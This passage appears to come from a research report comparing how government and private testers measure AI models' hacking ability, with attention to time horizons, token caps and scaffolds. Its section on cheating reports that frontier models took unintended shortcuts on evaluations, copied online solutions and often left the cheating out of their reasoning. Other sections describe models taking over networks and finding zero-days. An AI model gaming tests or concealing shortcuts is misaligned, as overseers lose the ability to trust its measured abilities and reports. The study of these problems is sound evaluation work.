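AISI ran too few attempts to rule out modest differences between the two models. It also left out exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have caught up with Mythos 5 at attacking networks but still be well behind at attacking browsers.

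Mythos 5's failure on Zero Energy makes it less likely that Mythos Preview could have solved that network in the spring, and more likely that the Astra models' success reflects progress since then.

### A shorter lag can hide a wider gap

The lag in months and the gap in ability can move in opposite directions. If the time horizons of the best closed-weight models double every D months, and open-weight models are L months behind, then the closed-weight horizon is longer by a factor of

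2^(L ÷ D)

If the lag in 2025 was eight months, the middle of AISI's range, and horizons doubled every eight months, the best closed-weight models could manage tasks twice as long as the best open-weight ones. By July 2026 the middle of the range had fallen to 5.5 months, and AISI's estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. On those figures, the closed-weight models could manage tasks 2.25 times as long, so the gap in ability would have grown slightly while the lag shrank by almost a third. This is only an illustration, since both doubling times are uncertain, but it explains how AISI could report a narrowing lag in the same month that it found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the American models.

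The lag is the more useful figure for a company deciding how quickly to improve its defences, because it indicates when an attacker might have today's best closed-weight abilities without safeguards. The gap is more useful for judging what open-weight models can do now. In December, the best open-weight model that AISI had tested could sometimes take over a small network with basic defences, but it failed all 12 attempts on a network that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved in all 12 of its attempts.

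In July AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that, for attacks on networks, they largely have. If the same delay of four to seven months applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, an open-weight model would match it between about March and June 2027. AISI and the NCSC both expect this sometime in 2027. Their wider window seems wise, because the Astra models had to find their own way into systems with no planted weakness, and no open-weight model has yet done that in AISI's tests.

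## Do specialist testers find the same trend?

Lyptus Research, the small Australian group that applied METR's method to hacking, found that the time horizons of leading models have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's estimate is 4.7 months. The two groups used different tasks and experts, but most of the gap probably comes from their different start dates. Other specialist testers publish no doubling time, but models' scores on their tests rose sharply in 2026, especially for long attacks and for exploiting software flaws. One of these testers, Irregular, found almost no improvement in avoiding detection.

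### How Lyptus got its figure

Lyptus published its study in April 2026. Clark (2026) lists the study's seven benchmarks in *Import AI 452*. They range from NL2Bash, in which a model turns a plain English instruction into a computer command, to CyberGym, in which it writes code that triggers a known flaw in real software. Three of the seven consist of capture-the-flag puzzles. Ten professionals who test systems by attacking them helped calibrate the human completion times for the study's 291 tasks.

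The models range from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to several from early 2026. At the 50% success threshold Lyptus used, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours.

Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019. The two ends of the chart give the same figure. The Decoder reports a horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2, and 3.2 hours is 384 times as long, or about 8.6 doublings in seven years. But Clark's list has only three models from before 2024 and none from 2023, so the study provides little evidence of how growth varied in the early years. The 5.7-month figure is based on more models. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were above both trend lines, two months before AISI saw much larger jumps from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

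The study grew out of a pilot in June 2025, in which Peters used tasks that take a person from half a second to 25 hours. The pilot gave a doubling time of about five months, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Eight months later, the best models had a horizon 32 times as long. A doubling time of 5.7 months would explain only about a 2.6-fold increase over that period, so most of the remaining factor of 12 must come from changes in the method.

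Peters (2025), in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, explains that the pilot was flawed because it gave each model one attempt per task, relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times, and took all its longer tasks from hacking competitions. Many of the human times also relied on "first blood", the time the fastest team in a contest took to solve a puzzle, and a typical expert would take longer. In reply to a reader, Peters agreed that this could be a large part of why the horizons were so short.

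The choice of expert matters in other studies too. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) calculated a 50% horizon for AI from the results of *Cyber Apocalypse*, a public hacking contest whose entrants ranged from casual players to professionals. The horizon changed depending on what share of top human teams counted as experts.

Despite all this, the pilot's doubling time held up surprisingly well. Lyptus's two attempts produced very different horizons but similar doubling times, about five months and 5.7 months. As with AISI's timings, an error that changes every human time by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons.

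Lyptus appears not to have updated the study since April. The group sells no security products but depends on donors. It says in its funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, that it has run out of money. Joel Becker of METR said there that the study "compares favorably to UK AISI's analogous work". Becker funded the study, so he is hardly neutral, but he also thought the newest models would solve all of its tasks. Peters agreed that the tasks would be too easy at higher token budgets. He also told donors that people can overstate what current models can do, because attacking a defended company is very different from solving isolated tasks.

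### Why 5.7 months and not 4.7?

| | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 291, largely from existing benchmarks | 70 to 96, depending on the version of its own suite |
| Human times | Estimates that ten professionals helped calibrate | Timings for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest |
| Success threshold | 50% | 80% |
| Token budget per task | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Start of the trend | 2024 | Late 2024 |

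The starting date alone could explain nearly all of the difference. Lyptus's trend line includes Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which came out before reasoning models, while AISI's starts with reasoning models. Suppose that horizons doubled every eight months from March to December 2024, as in AISI's older estimate, and every 4.7 months from then until February 2026. They would then have doubled every 5.6 months on average over the whole period, almost exactly what Lyptus found. This is only an illustration, because AISI's eight-month estimate also covers part of 2023 and much of 2025.

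METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the dates it covers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 172 days when METR used only models from 2023 onwards and left out its shortest tasks. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, though METR concluded that extrapolating from so few models would not be reliable. A later start doesn't always give a faster trend, but over a short period two or three models can greatly change the result.

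The choice of success threshold probably has little effect on the doubling time. AISI's method models the odds of success as (h ÷ t)^k, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the task length and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore h divided by 4^(1 ÷ k). If k is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate. The doubling times would differ only if k were higher or lower for newer models than for older ones. In November 2025, AISI found a doubling time of eight months at both thresholds.

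The threshold does change the horizons themselves. If k is 1, Lyptus's 50% horizon of 3.2 hours becomes 48 minutes at 80%. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At AISI's pace, that would grow to about half an hour by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. So the two groups' results are closer than they first appear, though this comparison is tentative because Lyptus's k is unknown.

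Token budgets can change the trend a good deal, but two million and 2.5 million tokens are too close to matter much here. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 with ten million tokens instead of two million. If equal percentage increases in the budget bring equal percentage gains, a budget of 2.5 million would lengthen its horizon by about 18%. Even if the 2024 models gained nothing from the larger budget, that would shorten Lyptus's doubling time by only about 0.3 months.

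By the same reasoning, the full ten million tokens would cut it to about four months. That is an extreme case, since the older models would probably have gained something from the extra tokens too, but it explains why Lyptus thinks it has underestimated the rate of progress.

The effect of the tasks is harder to judge. Lyptus relied heavily on public benchmarks, and newer models may have seen solutions to them in training. That would make growth look faster than it is, so it can't explain why Lyptus's trend is slower than AISI's. The mix of skills tested could make growth look either faster or slower. Separating that effect from the others would require running the same models on both sets of tasks.

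### A check from software engineering

AISI calculated the usually cited doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. It used METR's 80% time horizons for leading models from o1-preview onwards, excluding Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time to four months.

| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
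| Lyptus, hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Programming is a large part of hacking, so we would expect the two skills to grow together. METR's result is also useful because its human times are better documented than most. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. It runs each model six times per task and checks suspicious successes for cheating.

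METR's check is only partly separate from AISI's and Lyptus's. Its suite of more than a hundred tasks includes some cybersecurity, and it tested many of the same models. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone doing similar work in a regular job. As with Lyptus's pilot, this would distort the horizons more than the doubling time.

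METR has also examined how an average success rate breaks down by task, which AISI's published figures don't show. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If hacking is similar, retrying helps an attacker on some tasks but not others.

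METR's tasks have also become too short to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 4.2-month trend is therefore better evidence about 2025 than about the period since.

### Irregular's tests on real software

Later in 2026, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, on three sets of tasks. The most demanding, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, so the model may have to find a flaw that even the manufacturer doesn't know about. Irregular reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86.

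| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| All | 15% | 38% | 3.5 |

The overall improvement is far too large to be luck, but scores did not always fall as the labelled difficulty rose. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels are Irregular's predictions of difficulty, and they were poor predictions for these two models. In UK AISI's test of o1, by contrast, the score fell steeply from the lowest level to the next.

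Irregular's levels may reflect what human experts find hard, which isn't always what stops an AI model. Small numbers may also have contributed, since chance could easily move each of Sol's percentages by four or five points, but that is too little to hide the steep fall you would expect between Easy and Hard. Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is therefore weak evidence that it can do what Irregular's staff consider hard work, and the total of 86 is more informative than the breakdown.

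Only the Elite label matched the results, and even that match is less certain than it looks. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the three lower levels must contain at least about 200 challenges to fit the totals of 34 and 86, which leaves at most about 26 Elite challenges. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of 26 challenges would still fail all of them about one time in 15.

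Irregular has used CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks, for longer than FrontierCyber, and several developers publish their scores on it. For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI collected results from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and confirmed with Irregular that the labs' scores are comparable. The table combines these results with Irregular's own.

| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
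|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3 Codex, from early in the year, describes a model that was strong on well-defined tasks but got worse when it had to coordinate a long operation. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar failure in the Chinese model, which often completed the early stages of an attack but couldn't carry its progress through the rest. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

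Irregular's comparison seems to show growth at more than twice AISI's pace. Under the simple curve with k equal to 1, doubling a model's horizon also doubles its odds of success on any task. Going from 27% to 59% multiplies the odds by almost four, or about two doublings of the horizon. At AISI's rate, that would take about nine months, but Astra came out at most about four months after Sol.

But Sol wasn't the best model on this test when it came out. Mythos 5 had already scored 36.7% in June. From that score, the odds rose about 2.5 times in at most five months, only slightly faster than the six months it would take at AISI's rate. Comparing successive models from one company can exaggerate growth at the frontier if that company had fallen behind. The estimate is crude, since it uses two scores on ten scenarios and an assumed curve, but it doesn't contradict AISI's trend.

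Irregular's contracts with AI developers give it reasons both to understate and to overstate the risk from their models. Irregular praises OpenAI's commitment to testing in its report on Astra, and it could lose a customer by publishing a harsh report. But reports of dangerous new abilities increase demand for the testing it sells. These incentives are less likely to have affected its comparison of Sol with Astra than its general verdict on Astra's risk, because it used the same version of FrontierCyber for both models and the challenges have objectives that a tester can verify.

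### Two wider comparisons

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores by date. The scores rose in a straight line from early 2025 until the April version of Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

AISI's tasks were too short to show how far above the trend the two models were, but these figures help estimate it. If Epoch AI's line rises at the same pace as AISI's, a seven-month lead means a time horizon about 2.8 times as long as expected from the trend. On the same assumption, the interval for Mythos Preview corresponds to 1.6 to 6.8 times.

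The index also includes some newer tests that the best models hadn't yet mastered. One is ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws in browsers, the Linux operating system and other programs. Its creators estimate that a full takeover is possible for only 60–70% of those flaws, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. Otherwise, a model that had solved everything solvable would appear to be only about 65% of the way there.

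Epoch AI, a research group rather than a security company, didn't run most of the tests in its index. The index includes AISI's narrow tasks and two early ranges, some of Lyptus's results, CyScenarioBench, and scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models. AISI's ranges are among the tests that raised Mythos Preview's score most. The index therefore summarizes the evidence well, but it is only partly independent confirmation of AISI's trend.

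The consulting company Booz Allen describes its own tests in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Its Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores. For the first, the model searches compiled programs for both planted and previously unknown flaws, without seeing the source code. The second depends on how far the model gets through seven stages of an attack on a live corporate network, from scouting it to taking control. Booz Allen runs the attack both with and without login details, and takes the results from the network's logs rather than the model's account.

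Of the 18 American and Chinese models in the first edition, only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. It scored 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the attack, so its index was 80. Grok 4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46, according to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026). Mythos led Sol by much more here than on CyScenarioBench, where Sol was two points below Mythos Preview and ten below Mythos 5.

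Booz Allen's follow-up shows that its ranking may mean little for an attacker with good tools. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the company gave the 15th-place model an attack harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and helps it stay on track. With the harness, the model matched the leader. CBINEWS identifies the 15th-place model as Claude Sonnet, which had scored 13 on its own. Testing every model under identical conditions makes the models easier to compare, but it can miss most of what a weaker model could do with better software.

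Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) can't yet confirm a growth rate. It first appeared in September 2026. CBINEWS reports that Booz Allen forecast that most of the other 17 models would match Mythos within six months, but scores from a single date can't support that forecast. Booz Allen has since revised the rankings and expanded the index to 30 models. The earlier results are still available, so the index could become a useful record of change.

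Booz Allen has the clearest commercial interest of these testers. It announced the index together with Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). The index's log-based scoring makes the results harder to inflate, but the company's warnings that the United States must act quickly also serve as advertising.

### Skills that have improved, and one that hasn't

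The testers agree most closely about long attacks. On AISI's ranges and CyScenarioBench, which both require a model to follow a plan through many steps, models went from no complete solutions to frequent ones during 2026. The testers also agree that models have become much better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored well ahead of GPT-5.5 at this in both CAISI's browser tests and Epoch AI's index. On Irregular's short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, average success rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra.

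The ability to find new flaws is harder to measure. In June, Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at it than earlier models. After some companies got access to the model, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

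Irregular's later results are stronger evidence of improvement because Astra and Sol faced the same systems. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a popular database that could let an attacker run commands on the server. It also broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code in web pages. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps such code away from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would need another flaw to get past it. Irregular says that if both models had the same price per token, successful runs would cost substantially less with Astra, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply from spending more.

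The exception is avoiding detection, where Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra failed two of Irregular's 22 short challenges on every attempt, and both must have been evasion tasks, because it had a perfect record in the other two categories. Sol's score left plenty of room for improvement, so easy tasks alone don't explain the lack of progress. But two models from one company, tested on a handful of tasks, aren't enough to show that evasion has stalled everywhere.

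Lyptus Research has proposed a more realistic test than any of these, in which professional hackers and AI models would attack the same real companies that agree to take part. Two professionals cost about $30,000 a week, so a single engagement of a few weeks could cost more than Lyptus's entire original study.

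## What makes the measurements read too low or too high?

A hacking score can be too low because the tester stopped the model early, or too high because the model found a way to pass the task without solving it as intended. Stopping models early is probably the larger error in AISI's results. It also affects newer models more than older ones, so it makes progress look slower than it is.

### Two governments, two ways of counting tokens

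AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks and 100 million on its ranges. CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens for each CTF-Archive puzzle and 300 messages for each browser flaw in ExploitBench. AISI's cap on narrow tasks is probably stricter than CAISI's cap on similar puzzles, even though its token count is higher.

The scaffold resends the whole record at every step, so most of the tokens in a long run are text the model has already read. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI, count all of this repeated text towards the budget. CAISI counts every token the model writes, 23% of the new tokens it reads, and a further 2% of everything it reads, including repeats.

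Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, half of them written by the model. After n steps, the model has written 500n tokens and read roughly 500n². If AISI counts tokens this way on its narrow tasks, the two caps stop the run at very different points:

AISI: 500n + 500n² = 2.5 million, so n is about 70 steps

CAISI: 730n + 10n² = 1 million, so n is about 280 steps

The ratio would change if the steps were longer or the scaffold condensed the record. But one million weighted tokens can cover more work than 2.5 million ordinary ones.

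Under a cap on messages, a message that contains a long program uses no more of the model's allowance than one that lists the files in a folder.

CAISI uses the same weighted token budgets and scaffold for every model, so its scores are comparable with one another but less comparable with other testers' results. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, scaffold and budget differ.

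### What models do with more tokens

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to worry about their caps because most models stopped making progress early, when they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study with Irregular, reports that this had changed.

AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and the older ones also improved, but by less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

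In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need roughly 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

With 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $7,000 per model, which is a significant expense for a tester that examines many models. An attacker interested in one target needs far fewer runs, so a serious one would probably spend well above AISI's usual cap on each.

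Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the token budget grows, because more runs have time to finish. It later rises, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wants value for money would sensibly choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but testing at that budget doesn't measure the most a model can do.

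The study had too few runs to measure success rates precisely. AISI also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which condensed the record so that long runs could continue.

McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on hacking puzzles, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At that cap, all ten models' scores were still rising at a rate of at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low threshold for improvement, but it means that even 50 million tokens did not show any model's full ability. AISI later found that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens.

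Larger token budgets also raise scores on the simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's first study of its ranges, reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. However, McFadyen and colleagues found two models that levelled off on The Last Ones, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability and Mythos Preview had little of the attack left to complete.

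More computing helps more in some fields than in others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled a budget of 16 million tokens, and the score rose by only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as it can when it tries out an attack.

Giving a model more time doesn't help with some security problems. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break encryption schemes. Raising the time limit from two hours to 16 increased Claude Mythos 5's score on one tier of tasks from 42 to 47 out of 49. Across the whole benchmark, however, the model failed 386 tasks under both limits. Many of them couldn't be solved within any practical time limit, and some were full-strength schemes that nobody knows how to break in the time available.

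### Why the cap hides more of a newer model's ability

AISI's July 2026 study, *More compute, more capability*, helps explain why a fixed cap affects models unequally. For each of 78 hacking tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any of 11 models had needed to solve it, and compared this with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

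A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens and a one-hour task needs millions. No model finished the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

A fixed cap therefore stops models on the longest tasks first. This lowers the scores of newer models that could have solved those tasks, but has little effect on older models, which would probably have failed them anyway.

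The rule of thumb has important exceptions. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more with only 2.5 million tokens each, which is far too few by that rule. AISI acknowledges that individual tasks vary a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models use fewer tokens on the hacking tasks they can solve, so they can do more work under a fixed cap. This offsets some of the cap's effect, but AISI still found that newer models gain more from a larger budget.

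When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's 80% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the horizon at the frontier grew from two hours to 14. The larger budget lengthened newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which shortened the doubling time and made AISI's trend for the past year about 60% steeper.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million. Both ranges are much shorter than AISI's usual figure of 4.7 months, which covers a longer period and leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

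The 60% figure is consistent with the March study. GPT-5, one of the models on AISI's chart, came out about eight and a half months before GPT-5.5, enough time for horizons to double about 3.3 times at the lower budget. A trend 60% steeper would add two more doublings, so the larger budget should lengthen the newest models' horizons about four times as much as GPT-5's. If it lengthens theirs sevenfold, it should lengthen GPT-5's slightly less than twofold, which fits the smaller gains that AISI and Irregular found for older models.

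The size of the change is still uncertain. The trend is based on a handful of models, and in May 2026 AISI's longest task was 12 hours, too short to test a 14-hour horizon. Small errors in the doubling time also make a large difference over a year. A doubling time of 45 days implies growth of about 280 times, while 50 days implies about 160 times.

The 2.5-million-token results are still useful because they show how much models have improved at a fixed and fairly low budget, and many attackers will want cheap attacks. But they don't show how much a well-funded attacker's options have grown. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, which would show both. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to find how large a budget must be before a model stops solving new tasks.

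### Simple scaffolds and repeated attempts

AISI and CAISI both use simple scaffolds. CAISI uses a ReAct scaffold that comes with AISI's free software, in which the model alternates between reasoning and taking an action. McFadyen and colleagues also used a ReAct scaffold, and they list relying on a single scaffold as a limitation. AISI says its simple scaffold lowers success rates, as the token cap does. Because the two governments use such similar software, agreement between their results can't show how much higher models would score with better tools.

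A simple scaffold could make progress look either faster or slower than it is. Booz Allen's attack harness brought the 15th-placed model level with the leader. If better scaffolds generally help weaker models most, tests with simple ones exaggerate the gap between old and new models. But newer models might be able to use complicated tools that would only confuse older ones, in which case simple scaffolds would understate the gap. Nobody appears to have measured AISI's trend with two different scaffolds.

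Repeated attempts may also narrow the gap between older and newer models. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. On TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, the chance of at least one success was 72.0% with ten attempts, compared with 65.7% for the single long one. The benefit was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. None of the benchmarks tested hacking and the comparison covered only six models, but the result suggests that an attacker who can retry may lose less by using an older model than average success rates imply.

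### How often models try to cheat

Scores can also be too high if models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI searched the records of its hacking tests with an automated monitor and found that all five models it examined had tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

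| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate is 67 of 475 runs. The other percentages fit the same total, which would be five attempts at each of 95 tasks. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be luck, but the differences between models next to each other in the table could be luck.

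These figures count attempts, many of which failed, and they are minimums because the monitor may have missed some. Before publishing a capability result, AISI's staff read through the records to check that cheating hasn't inflated it. As far as AISI knows, none of its published results includes a successful cheat, but reviewers could have mistaken one for an honest success.

AISI found no easy substitute for this work. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and AISI couldn't see every model's full reasoning.

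Undetected cheating could make a model's time horizon look too long. Suppose a model appears to solve tasks of a certain length 80% of the time, but 14 of those percentage points come from cheating, so its true success rate is 66%. Under the simple curve for time horizons with k equal to 1, its reported 80% horizon would be about twice as long as it should be. If only the newest model on AISI's chart had its horizon inflated this much, a true doubling time of about seven months would have appeared as 4.7 months.

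That would be a serious error, but the example assumes that every attempt succeeded, that AISI's reviewers missed them all, and that older models never cheated. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. If the same is true of successful cheating, then cheating would raise all the horizons without changing the doubling time much. However, all five models date from 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of how cheating has changed since 2024.

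### Online solutions and faulty tasks

In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its earlier tests, then had people check the cases of successful cheating. On the 40 Cybench puzzles, it found three instances of GPT-5 using a solution from the internet to solve a puzzle, and one of o3 doing so. It found none for the other models, most of which were older or weaker.

If GPT-5's Cybench score comes from these runs, online solutions to three of the 40 puzzles would add at most 7.5 percentage points to it. GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4 on Cybench by almost 27 points, so those solutions can't explain most of its lead. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common than successes.

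Some tasks in CVE-Bench accepted results that a model had produced without exploiting the intended flaw, and several models, including GPT-4o and o1, received credit this way. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, who helped create the benchmark, describe how they corrected it. One correction affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%. Another affected nine tasks and lowered them by up to 32.5%.

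The two problems distort a trend in opposite directions. Only the more capable models found Cybench solutions online, which makes progress look faster. The faults in CVE-Bench raised the score of even GPT-4o, a much weaker model, which makes the starting point too high and progress look slower. Both benchmarks contribute to CAISI's chart of hacking ability over time, so the errors may partly cancel out. CAISI planned to adopt the corrections to CVE-Bench, but it is unclear whether it then retested the older models.

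CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the centre's response to cheating. Models taking its hacking tests may now install software and visit approved websites but can't browse freely. CAISI has also clarified its rules, and recommends that testers discard runs that break them or mark those runs as failures.

If a test limits models to too few approved websites, it will understate what they could do outside the laboratory. CAISI saw models use the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading software manuals, and a real attacker could do the same.

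### One model, 11 hours or more than 270

Measured ability can depend heavily on whether testers mark a run as a failure, as METR (2026) shows in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard ReAct scaffold. METR calculated its 50% time horizon on software tasks in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
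|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At the doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data, that difference would equal about 19 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

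If METR counts cheating as success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure makes the horizon too short whenever the model could also have solved the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. As a result, the confidence interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than a year.

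METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other leading models, judging by the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This makes 11 hours much more plausible than 270, although the true figure could still be well above 11. METR also notes that the wording of a task and the scaffold's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have seen less cheating from the same model.

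These figures come from software tasks, so they can't be applied directly to hacking. But they show that which tasks a model cheats on matters as much as how often it cheats. In the earlier example, cheating spread evenly across tasks doubled the horizon at most. A few undetected cheats on AISI's longest tasks could inflate it more, because the suite has so few tasks of that length.

### Which way the errors point

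The token cap probably distorts AISI's time horizons more than cheating does. Raising the cap lengthened the horizon about sevenfold for frontier models, and AISI's manual review should have caught most successful cheats. The published horizons are therefore more likely to understate what the best models can do than to overstate it. It is less clear whether the measured growth rate is too low or too high, because that depends on how each problem affected old models compared with new ones.

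The table also includes the small number of runs on the ranges and the uneven difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's software tasks. "Level" means the scores or horizons, and "slope" means how fast they appear to grow.

| Source of error | Direction | Level, slope or both |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token cap | Ability too low, growth too slow | Both |
| Simple scaffold | Ability too low, effect on growth unknown | Level, perhaps slope |
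| Undetected cheating | Ability too high, growth too fast if newer models succeed at it more | Level, perhaps slope |
| Cheating marked as failure | Ability too low if the model could have succeeded honestly | Level, and slope if cheating rates change |
| Solutions found online (Cybench) | Newer models too high, growth too fast | Both |
| Faulty tasks (CVE-Bench) | Scores too high even for older models, growth probably too slow | Both |
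| Restricted internet access | Ability too low | Mainly level |
| Few long tasks | Either direction | Both, mostly for the newest models |
| Few runs on the ranges | Either direction, by chance | Level |
| Uneven steps in difficulty | Growth too fast at some task lengths and too slow at others | Slope |

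## Where did limits on access narrow the conclusions?

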